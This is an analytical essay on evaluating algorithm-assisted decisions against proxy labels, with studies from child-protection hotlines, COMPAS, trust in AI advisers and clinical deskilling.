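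The same calculation works for human decisions. Suppose a label marks only children who are in danger but may miss some of them, and it marks 200 of 1,000 referrals. Carl and Dee each decide which of the 1,000 to investigate. Carl investigates 100 of the 200 marked children and Dee investigates 120, so their measured sensitivities are 50% and 60%. If the label missed 20 other children in danger, and Carl investigated all of them and Dee none, then both investigated 120 of the 220 children in danger. An error affecting 2% of referrals could therefore erase Dee's lead.

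That is the worst case, and it may be unlikely. If the label missed children at random, neither worker's expected sensitivity would change, however many it missed. But an evaluator can't tell from the case files alone which situation applies, so Fogliato and colleagues report the full range.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, measured against recorded reoffending, COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Critics replied that unequal error rates are to be expected when re-arrest rates differ between groups.

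Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen if Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate and the police had missed some white reoffenders. For the rates to be equal, 12% of white defendants would have to be undetected reoffenders. For most ways of dividing these undetected reoffenders between high and low scores, the racial disparities in COMPAS's errors would be larger than the recorded ones.

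They also show that missed crimes by white defendants cannot have exaggerated both disparities, however many hidden reoffenders there are. The recorded false-positive rate for white defendants was 23%, and the false-negative rate was 48%. The true gap in false positives could be smaller than the recorded gap only if at most 23% of hidden reoffenders had high-risk scores, whereas the true gap in false negatives could be smaller only if at least 52% did.

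These calculations assume that police made no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete. The researchers call both assumptions implausible but use them to keep the mathematics simple. They extend their results to cases where both groups' records are incomplete. They also studied sentencing data from Pennsylvania, where a tool they built appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. They conclude from the two datasets that even a small bias in the label can cast doubt on such findings.

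Their method handles one kind of label error at a time. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) offers a more general approach based on causal diagrams. This approach can incorporate existing models of proxy labels in joint decisions by people and algorithms.

The evaluator still needs evidence from outside the case files to decide how much label error is plausible. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug crimes. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests. An evaluator should therefore allow for a larger racial difference in label error for drug arrests than for violent crime arrests.

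## What did child-protection studies find when they looked beyond the tool's own label?

Hospital records from Pittsburgh showed that children with high hotline scores had more injuries. But the records covered referrals from before workers had the tool, so they could not show whether workers decide better when they see the score. Grimon and Mills (2026) tested this in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial in Colorado. The tool in the trial predicts removal to foster care, but they judged it by children's later hospital visits.

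### The Colorado trial

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. They read the allegation, look up the family's history and decide together whether to send an investigator, which they do for about 30% of referrals.

The tool estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years, and gives the team a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. The tool bases its estimate mostly on the family's past contact with child-protection services and does not use the current allegation. Teams could already look up nearly all of this history themselves. They did not have to consult the tool, and no score made investigation the default. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases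 where one was available.

From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly selected which families' scores the teams could see. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

Grimon and Mills linked these children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that research has associated with maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigator may send a child with an untreated problem to a doctor, and counting that visit would make a good decision look harmful. They then put the six counts on a common scale, so that rare and frequent kinds of visit had equal weight, and averaged them into a "harm index".

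The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available (P = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children who entered foster care during the trial than among other children.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
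| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

Much of the difference came from the worst-affected children. The share of children whose index was in the top 1% of the whole sample was 1.5% without the score and about 0.6% with it.

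### Better choices without following the score

Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, and at each score they investigated almost the same share of families as teams without it. Grimon and Mills suggest two reasons. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another visit might have achieved little.

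Teams that had the score seem to have chosen different families to investigate. The researchers checked this by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment made the groups with and without the score alike at the start, and none of these children was investigated after that first referral. If they later came to less harm in one group, its teams had probably been better at recognising who was safe. The children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

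The difference was largest among children who scored 20. For those whom teams left alone, the average index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's mean when teams had not seen the score, and about 0.1 above it when they had.

Another check relied on investigators instead of hospitals. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11% when it had one. They did not normally know the score, so a high one is unlikely to have made them look harder.

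When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words about timing such as "new" and "prior". Both increases were about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some work piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed since the last report. The benefit was concentrated in difficult referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have prompted a similar discussion.

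### What the removal label would have concluded

Suppose ten families all score 20, and an analyst treats that score as advice to investigate. A team visits three of them. One of the three has a child in danger if the team chooses without the score, and all three do if it chooses with the score. The team agrees with the tool on three of the ten families both times, so an evaluator who measured agreement would conclude that the tool made no difference.

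The trial's figures on removal would have led to a similar conclusion, since the tool had no detectable effect on removal, its own label. The county removed 3.5% of children without the score and 0.3 percentage points more with it, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.7.

Removals were so rare that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in them. The true effect on removals could have been as favourable as the effect on injuries, so these results don't prove that removals and hospital visits lead to different conclusions about the tool.

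Researchers running a larger trial would still have to decide whether more or fewer removals would be the better result, because better-chosen investigations can either lead to removals or prevent them. Hospital injuries are easier to interpret because fewer is normally better.

### Comparing the teams with the tool alone

The trial had no group in which the tool decided by itself, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group might have fared. They ranked the control group by score and supposed that the tool would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams. That gives four kinds of case:

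- The team and the tool would both investigate. The child's hospital record shows the outcome.
- Neither would investigate. The record again shows the outcome.
- The team investigated but the tool would not have. The researchers assume that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the tool.
- The tool would have investigated but the team did not. The researchers reduce the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit of a visit, and try a range of values for that benefit.

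Ben-Michael and colleagues had the same problem of missing outcomes in Dane County and reported the full range of possible error rates for the tool, whereas Grimon and Mills calculated only a best case for theirs.

Teams with the score did slightly better than this best case, or about equally well if a visit reduced harm by more than a full standard deviation. A benefit that large is hard to believe, given that children in foster care differed from other children by less than half as much. But the teams' advantage was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract concludes that people with the tool would outperform the tool alone, but the calculation better supports the weaker claim that letting the tool decide would probably not have reduced harm any further.

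The researchers also tested a hypothetical tool that ranked children by the harm they later suffered. It did better than the teams if a visit reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. A tool with better information or a better target might therefore still do better than the teams.

### How strong is the evidence?

The fall in the harm index is only just significant at the 5% level (P = 0.046), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.099 standard deviations to a fall of 0.001. All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the falls is significant at that level by itself. The interval for injuries, for example, runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The six falls are also not independent evidence, because the categories overlap. A child who arrives by ambulance with a broken arm can count under both injuries and high-priority admissions.

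Grimon and Mills registered the trial and the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them. They report several alternatives to the index, with P values from 0.045 to 0.100. The weakest result comes from counting each relevant hospital visit once, which is arguably the simplest method. They prefer the index because the simple count mostly reflects high-priority admissions, the most common kind. They also did not register the finding about the top 1% in advance.

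Group assignment also had problems. The researchers dropped 238 children because the software had overwritten their original group, and another 80 moved from the control group to the other group during the trial. Under the extreme assumption that none of those 80 had a relevant hospital visit, the P value for the index rises to 0.101. An earlier draft reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between groups of children, but the researchers have since traced that result to an error in a statistical command, and the narrowing is not significant in the current version.

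Hospital visits are also a proxy, with the weaknesses already noted for the Pittsburgh study. Parents who have just met an investigator might also avoid hospitals, because staff there must report suspected abuse. That would lower the index without making any child safer. The total number of hospital visits barely changed, which counts against this explanation. Maltreatment recorded by a doctor, the outcome closest to the real goal, was too rare to show whether children were safer.

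The index also omits the fear and loss of privacy that an investigation causes families. The number of investigations stayed the same, so this omission matters less than it would if the tool had led to more of them.

Other agencies may not get the same result, because only 3.6% of the children in this study were recorded as Black, and decisions came from a discussion in which several people could question the score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a large county in the western United States where staff could see a similar score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, but the effect faded over time and did not extend to higher-risk referrals.

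The tool's designers had a stake in the result, because the Colorado trial belongs to a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose centre built the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills ran their own analysis, and we know about many of the weaknesses in their result only because they disclosed them.

### Overriding a miscalculated score

A fault in Allegheny County's hotline tool created a natural experiment, though nobody has run a comparable trial there. For more than a year after the launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what the workers did.

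The workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the score on their screens. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

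The likely explanation is that the workers could still open the underlying records, which were correct, and could hear the call. Most had also learned the job before the tool existed. That may matter, because *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions follow the score more closely than those of senior staff.

In this study, a good override is one that agrees with the score the tool should have shown. The comparison therefore shows that workers can compensate for bad input data, but not that they can tell when a correctly calculated score understates the danger to a child. If the model systematically underrated neglect, workers who noticed would do no better on this measure than workers who didn't.

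De-Arteaga and colleagues offer one check from outside the model. After an investigation, a different worker decides whether to open a case and provide services. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others. Opening a case is closer to a judgement about the child's needs than a recalculated score is. But it is a selective label, so the check does not cover the referrals that workers dismissed.

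### The workers' reasons

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues went to the Allegheny office to find out why workers disagree with the score. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work.

Many of the workers' reasons for disagreeing with the score concerned facts that the tool did not have. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the workers sent an investigator because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child.

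Workers also interpreted the records differently. Repeated reports can raise a family's score, but some come from separated parents who keep reporting each other. A screener who has spoken to the people involved may recognise such a "retaliation report". One screener disregarded a parent's criminal history because the last ten years were clean.

In all of these overrides, workers disagreed with the tool's prediction, so a good label would count the sound overrides as correct. The objection described earlier, that the tool looks too far ahead, is about what the tool should predict, so the placement record can't settle it.

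Agreement with the tool is also ambiguous. Kawakami and colleagues found that pressure from the organisation affected how much workers relied on the score, whatever they thought of it. Workers also knew little about how the tool worked, because the county deliberately limited what it told them for fear that they would manipulate the inputs. Some screeners therefore made a game of guessing the score before they ran the tool.

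The interviews show what workers were trying to do, but not how often they were right. For example, a screener who dismisses a report as retaliation may be ignoring a real warning.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Every measure so far depends on some view of which children were in danger. Researchers don't need such a view, or any outcome label, to compare the share of Black children a county investigates with the share of white children. But they can't tell from the shares alone how large a gap would be justified.

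*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared decisions by Allegheny's workers with a simulation in which the tool decided alone. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as one identity number shared by several children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with corrected data. The last row below uses its counts of children in the mandatory category.

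| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The researchers compare the second and third rows and conclude that workers reduced the disparity the tool would have produced. That comparison is not quite fair, because their version of the tool selects more children for investigation than the workers did, and a different cut-off would produce a different gap. The last row suggests that their conclusion still holds, because the workers' rates for both groups lie between those of the two rules, and both rules produce a larger gap than the workers did.

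The Colorado trial supports the same conclusion for other groups. With the number of investigations held constant, following the tool alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score investigated.

Workers in Allegheny may have narrowed the gap partly by discounting old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same research, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

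The accuracy findings no longer held after the data were corrected. In the original data, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict. In the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also compare scoring workers against the tool's targets to judging players at a game they are "not actually playing".

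### Where the studies conflict

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reach a more favourable view of the Allegheny tool. They compared referrals from before and after its introduction, between 2010 and 2020. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the gap in removals within three months, reducing it by about 1.7 points.

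This and Cheng and colleagues' finding can both be true because the two papers make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare how equally workers treated Black and white children before and after they had the tool. Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone. Workers with the tool could treat the children more equally than workers did before, and also more equally than the tool would alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the second comparison as purely theoretical because nobody designed the tool to work without people, but it matters to a county deciding how hard to make it for workers to override a score.

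The studies still disagree about how the gap changed over time. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, it fell by only 0.7 points, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly reduce or increase disparities. All three papers look at who was investigated, so different outcome measures can't explain the disagreement. Differences in data and methods are more likely causes. Rittenhouse and colleagues analyse ten years of referrals and check for earlier trends, while Stapleton and colleagues compare simple percentages of children over about three and a half years.

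The tool also changed decisions differently in the two counties. After it launched in Allegheny, workers investigated more high-scoring referrals and fewer low-scoring ones, but Colorado's teams did not shift in this way. This may be because Allegheny's default pushed workers to investigate the highest-scoring referrals, while Colorado's teams were free to ignore the score. The racial findings fit this explanation. In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed mainly among high-risk referrals, where the default applied. In Colorado, it narrowed among low-scoring children, although the sample included only 170 Black children.

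The claim that children became better off depends most on the choice of outcome. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives and false negatives both fell for Black and white children, and take this as evidence of improved welfare. But they define both errors by later removals, the outcome the tool predicts. If a county steers investigators towards families with a high predicted chance of removal, its decisions will match removals more often, even if removal is a poor guide to danger. The finding shows that workers became better at anticipating removals.

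By that standard, Allegheny's tool succeeded and Colorado's had no detectable effect. But the better evidence that a tool protected children comes from Colorado, where researchers measured harm outside the child-protection system, even though workers there did not follow the score more closely. Allegheny's tool may also have protected children, but testing that would require comparing later injuries among similar children whose workers did and did not see a score.

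## How does repeated practice change the scores?

The Colorado trial ran for about 16 months, and the same teams discussed families both with and without a score. People who have seen hundreds of scores may use the next one differently from beginners, and may also decide differently when they have no score. Averaging over all of a trial's cases mixes these changes together.

### Four effects of using a tool

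Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the changes by comparing how the same people would do at the same moment if they had used the tool more or less beforehand. Suppose a hotline has had a tool for a year. The table gives invented figures for the workers' accuracy on their next case.

| Earlier cases | Next case | Accuracy |
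|---|---|---|
| Never saw a score | No score | 70% |
| Never saw a score | Score shown for the first time | 72% |
| Always saw a score | Score shown | 69% |
| Always saw a score | Score taken away | 68% |

Each effect is the difference between two rows:

- The immediate effect is what the tool does at first use: 72 − 70 = +2 points.
- The habituation effect is what long use adds to or takes from that: 69 − 72 = −3 points.
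- The global effect compares always having the tool with never having it: 69 − 70 = −1 point.
- The skilling effect is what earlier use leaves behind once the tool is gone: 68 − 70 = −2 points. A negative value means that people have lost skill.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the accuracy at first use (72%) cancels: (72 − 70) + (69 − 72) = 69 − 70.

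A trial in which each worker handles only a few cases would measure roughly the immediate effect of the tool, a gain of two points. A county that adopted the tool on this evidence would have less accurate workers a year later. Switching the tool off for a day would also be misleading, because accuracy would fall from 69% to 68% and the tool would seem to help. The workers would have scored 70% if they had never used it.

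The signs of the effects also help in deciding what to do. If a tool does harm at first but helps with practice, workers could train on old cases before using it on real ones. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the advice only where it is most likely to be useful. But a benefit can fade because people accept everything the tool recommends or because they have begun to ignore it. The signs are the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend interviews to find out which has happened.

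Few trials examine whether the effect of an algorithm's help changes with repeated use or persists afterwards. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that gave at least some people an algorithm's help more than once. Only 51 (19%) examined either question. The exact count is uncertain because an AI tool searched for and screened the papers, and a single reviewer checked the data it extracted, changing the tool's answer on this point for 36 trials. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, also observes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session.

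### Why randomising case by case misleads

Like the Dane County trial, 52 of the 274 trials in the review randomised individual decisions. In these trials, each person has the tool for about half of their cases, so the results can't directly show what would happen if people had it for every case.

Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for three simple patterns of behaviour. With growing automation bias, people follow the advice more and more, whatever its quality. With alert fatigue, they follow it less each time it turns out to be wrong. With gradual calibration, they get better at telling good advice from bad.

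Suppose the tool is right in 75% of cases and people see its advice in half of them. Suppose also that with full use, people would eventually change how often they follow the advice by 20 percentage points. Their formulas then give these results for a long trial:

| Pattern | Change in accuracy from habit, full use | Same change in the trial | Trial's estimate of the global effect |
|---|---|---|---|
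| Growing automation bias | +10 points | +5 points | 5 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | −10 points | −5 points | 5 points too high |
| Gradual calibration | +20 points | +10 points | 10 points too low |

If automation bias leads people to follow the advice in another 20% of cases, they gain 15 points where the advice is right and lose 5 where it is wrong. The trial shows only half of this change because people see the advice only half the time.

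Automation bias improves accuracy here because of the model's assumption that people start out no more likely to follow good advice than bad. Under that assumption, relying more on any tool that is right over half the time is an improvement. A hotline worker who used to reject mainly bad advice would lose accuracy by following the tool more often, and the trial would then make the tool look better than it is.

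### Staggering when people start and stop

The alternative that Wang and Baiocchi propose assigns people, not cases, at random. Some have the tool throughout the trial and some never have it. Others start using it at staggered dates, and others have it from the beginning and lose it at staggered dates. In any given month, the researchers can then make four comparisons:

- People who have always had the tool against people who have never had it, for the global effect.
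- People who start that month against people who have never had it, for the immediate effect.
- People who have always had it against people who start that month, for the habituation effect.
- People who lose it that month against people who have never had it, for the skilling effect.

Workers are assigned to groups at random, so none of these estimates is biased as long as the workers don't influence one another. Colleagues who share an office probably do, so a trial may have to assign whole offices rather than individual workers.

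The main drawback of the staggered design is that it needs many people. A trial with 12 monthly periods has 24 different schedules, so it needs at least 24 workers to cover them all, and far more for a precise answer. Fewer people also remain on the "always" and "never" schedules as the trial goes on. In simulations of automation bias, the staggered design estimated the global effect with a smaller typical error than case-by-case randomisation only when the trial had about 175 people, if full use raised agreement by 20 points, or about 3,700, if it raised agreement by five. The median trial in the review had 89 people.

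For a trial of ordinary size, the biased method may therefore come closer to the true global effect, but it can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions. Researchers who need only the global effect can use a simpler design that gives some people the tool for every case and others for none. This avoids the bias and keeps everyone in the comparison.

### The same problem in court data

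*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) had already described this problem for judges. It models how readily a judge defers to the tool when the tool recommends a different decision. In one version, judges defer more often if more of their past cases came with a recommendation. In another, they can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, so they defer less often as the warnings accumulate. In a third, they lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes.

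Suppose the tool would detain 10 percentage points more defendants than the judges do, and that judges new to the tool follow it in half of the cases where they disagree. If using the tool in every case raises that share to 90%, detentions rise by 9 points. A trial that shows the tool in only half of the cases might raise the share to just 70%, and would then understate the effect as 7 points. If the judges' capacity is limited instead, the share might fall to 30% with the tool in every case and to 40% with it in half. The trial would then overstate the effect as 4 points, when using the tool in every case would increase detentions by 3.

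Raji and Liu also ran simulations on the Dane County data. In one setup, two simulated judges each saw the printout in half of their cases. In the other, one judge always saw it and the other never did. The estimated effect on decisions differed between the setups by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but differed little for white men. The simulations show what would happen if judges behaved as the models assume, not whether the Dane County judge behaved that way.

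Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier printouts affected later decisions in Dane County and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind of influence they describe. The test reshuffles which cases came with a printout but keeps the overall share the same, and in their models the influence depends on that share. The trial had only one judge, who saw the printout about half of the time, so there is no other share to compare.

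The same objection applies to the Colorado trial, because it randomised families rather than teams. If seeing scores taught the teams to ask better questions about every family, the families without a score benefited too, and the trial underestimated the tool's effect.

### What feedback on a proxy label would teach

All four effects are differences in some outcome, and Wang and Baiocchi take the choice of outcome as given. If the outcome is a proxy label, practice can raise the score while decisions get worse.

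In the earlier 1,000-case example, the worker's tool always matches the placement record. Suppose the worker now learns after each case whether the child entered foster care, and practises until every decision matches that record too.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 76% | 100% |
| Target accuracy | 88% | 84% |

The worker has corrected 100 real mistakes but stopped making 140 good overrides, so 40 fewer decisions are correct. If repeated use of the tool caused the change, the habituation effect would be +24 points measured by the label and −4 points measured by the target outcome.

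This result is deduced from invented numbers, not from an experiment. It assumes that the label's errors follow a pattern the worker can learn, and that the worker accepts the placement record as the right answer. Real hotline workers might wait two years to learn about a placement, and they might not accept the record as right if they know that a child was in danger. If the worker corrected all the real mistakes first, target accuracy would rise to 98% before it fell. If the worker learned both kinds of case at the same rate, target accuracy would fall by one point for every six points that measured accuracy rose.

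The same feedback would make the tool look more reliable than it is. In *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), people's belief in a tool combines what they were told with what they have seen:

Believed reliability = (k × stated reliability + times the tool proved right) ÷ (k + times checked)

Here k is the weight workers give the original statement, measured in cases of experience. Suppose a worker hears that the tool is right 80% of the time, gives this the weight of 10 cases, and then gets feedback on 50 cases. Judged by the placement record, the tool is right all 50 times, so the worker's belief rises to 58/60, or 97%. If the feedback showed which children were really in danger, the tool would be right about 42 times, and the belief would be 50/60, or 83%.

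Trattner argues that people check the evidence less when they think a tool is reliable, and that they learn mainly from the checks they make. They could therefore learn less with an accurate tool than with one they know makes mistakes. He has simulated the theory but not tested it on people, and it assumes that correct feedback follows every case. If the feedback came from a proxy label, people would have even less reason to check the evidence, so they would be less likely to notice when the label was wrong.

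None of the experiments below used a proxy label as feedback, so they test parts of this argument and not the whole.

### Learning how far to trust an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people need feedback to learn how good an AI's advice is. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half of the time, or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer. The questions had objectively correct answers, so the label and the target outcome were the same.

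The table shows how many students ended the fifth conversation with the AI's answer.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each question? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

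Experiment 3 is the strongest test because students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. Students who received feedback trusted the reliable adviser much more than the unreliable one, but the adviser's record made no significant difference to trust among students who received none. Trust started high and fell as students saw mistakes, so it stayed high among those without feedback.

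However, the feedback taught students about the adviser's record, not about the current question. In Experiment 3, the students answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI adviser then gave all of them a wrong answer. Two-thirds of those whose adviser had a perfect record until then still gave up their correct answer.

A hotline worker whose feedback comes from the placement record could likewise have a tool that seems never to be wrong. The experiment makes it more plausible that the worker would follow the tool even where the label is wrong, but the effect would probably be weaker because a hotline score comes without an argument. In Experiment 3, some students saw only a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and 25% of those who received feedback and good hints switched to the wrong answer.

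Real tools are also rarely right or wrong every time. In Experiment 1, the adviser that was right half the time persuaded 80% of students on the last question, a rate not significantly different from that of either other group. Five questions may be too few to learn how reliable such a tool is.

### AI as a trainer and as a tool

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital as they learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The label was unusually good because laboratory examination of tissue after surgery confirmed every cancer, and the benign cases had shown no significant change over three years of follow-up.

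In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then diagnosed 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to have the AI's help in the workshop, during diagnosis, in both or in neither. The AI marked the suspicious spot and gave a probability of cancer, along with measurements such as the spot's size.

| AI in the workshop | AI during diagnosis | Accuracy | Cancers found |
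|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 79% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 71% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 83% |

Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop did better on the later test, which they took without it, than those who had never had it, so they had learned something that lasted at least through the test. The trainees who had it in both phases did best, but the AI alone was slightly more accurate, at 83.3%.

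The accuracy score in the second row doesn't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms. Trainees who had AI only during diagnosis raised about 3.6 fewer false alarms per 30 scans than trainees who had no AI, but they missed about 1.2 more cancers. If a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the AI made their decisions worse.

The second experiment comes close to measuring a skilling effect, which was about +10 points. One group of new trainees had the AI for 15 scans and then read the next 15 without it. On those later scans they scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked alone throughout, and they also found more of the cancers.

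The AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans, but these trainees did not simply adopt its mistakes. While they had its help, they disagreed with it on 76% of the cases it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right. This is some evidence against the pessimistic deduction about proxy labels, because people who can examine the case may avoid learning a tool's mistakes. But the trainees started well below the AI's accuracy and had a lot to gain from it, whereas the worker in the 1,000-case example starts above the tool and has more to lose. The AI's errors also came from its predictions rather than its training labels, which were the results of tissue examinations. A tool trained on a biased label might repeat the same kind of mistake often enough for people to learn it.

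Learning from the same tool can also lead people to make the same mistakes. He et al. calculated how often committees of three trainees would be right by majority vote. Committees of trainees who had the AI only in the workshop would be right 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their errors were independent. That gap was slightly larger than the gap among trainees who had no AI, which is one more reason for caution about using expert agreement as a label.

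The form of the help probably matters too. Trattner describes a randomised experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. In the cancer experiments, the AI gave its answer, but the trainees could still see the whole scan and could win a prize for accuracy.

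### Skill after months of use

Thirty scans can't show how scores change over months. Colonoscopy has longer records because many hospitals now use software that marks possible polyps on the live video.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others that suggested doctors can lose skill. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The label was whether the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

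Neither the timing of the AI's introduction nor the choice of patients examined without it was randomized. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the adenoma detection rate among the remaining patients would fall even if no doctor had lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Their label was whether the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

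| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. After it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the less experienced doctors, the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven. They also had up to two years of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group that never used the AI, so we can't tell how much they improved through practice alone.

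Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might fade once people work alone again.

The labels also differ, because an adenoma needs laboratory confirmation, whereas the Norwegian doctors estimated the size of each polyp themselves. A doctor who began to judge 4 mm polyps as 5 mm would score higher without finding any more polyps. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors may overestimate size, which could help explain why they outscored senior doctors in every phase.

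Both labels are proxies for the real goal of preventing cancer. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which doctors who found more adenomas had fewer patients who later developed bowel cancer. But *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026) says that nobody has yet confirmed that AI-assisted detection reduces deaths, and that finding more tiny polyps may lead to unnecessary follow-up examinations. If the extra polyps found with AI are mostly harmless, a doctor's score on either measure could rise or fall by several points with little effect on how many patients develop cancer.

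## Does growing disagreement with the AI show learning or distrust?

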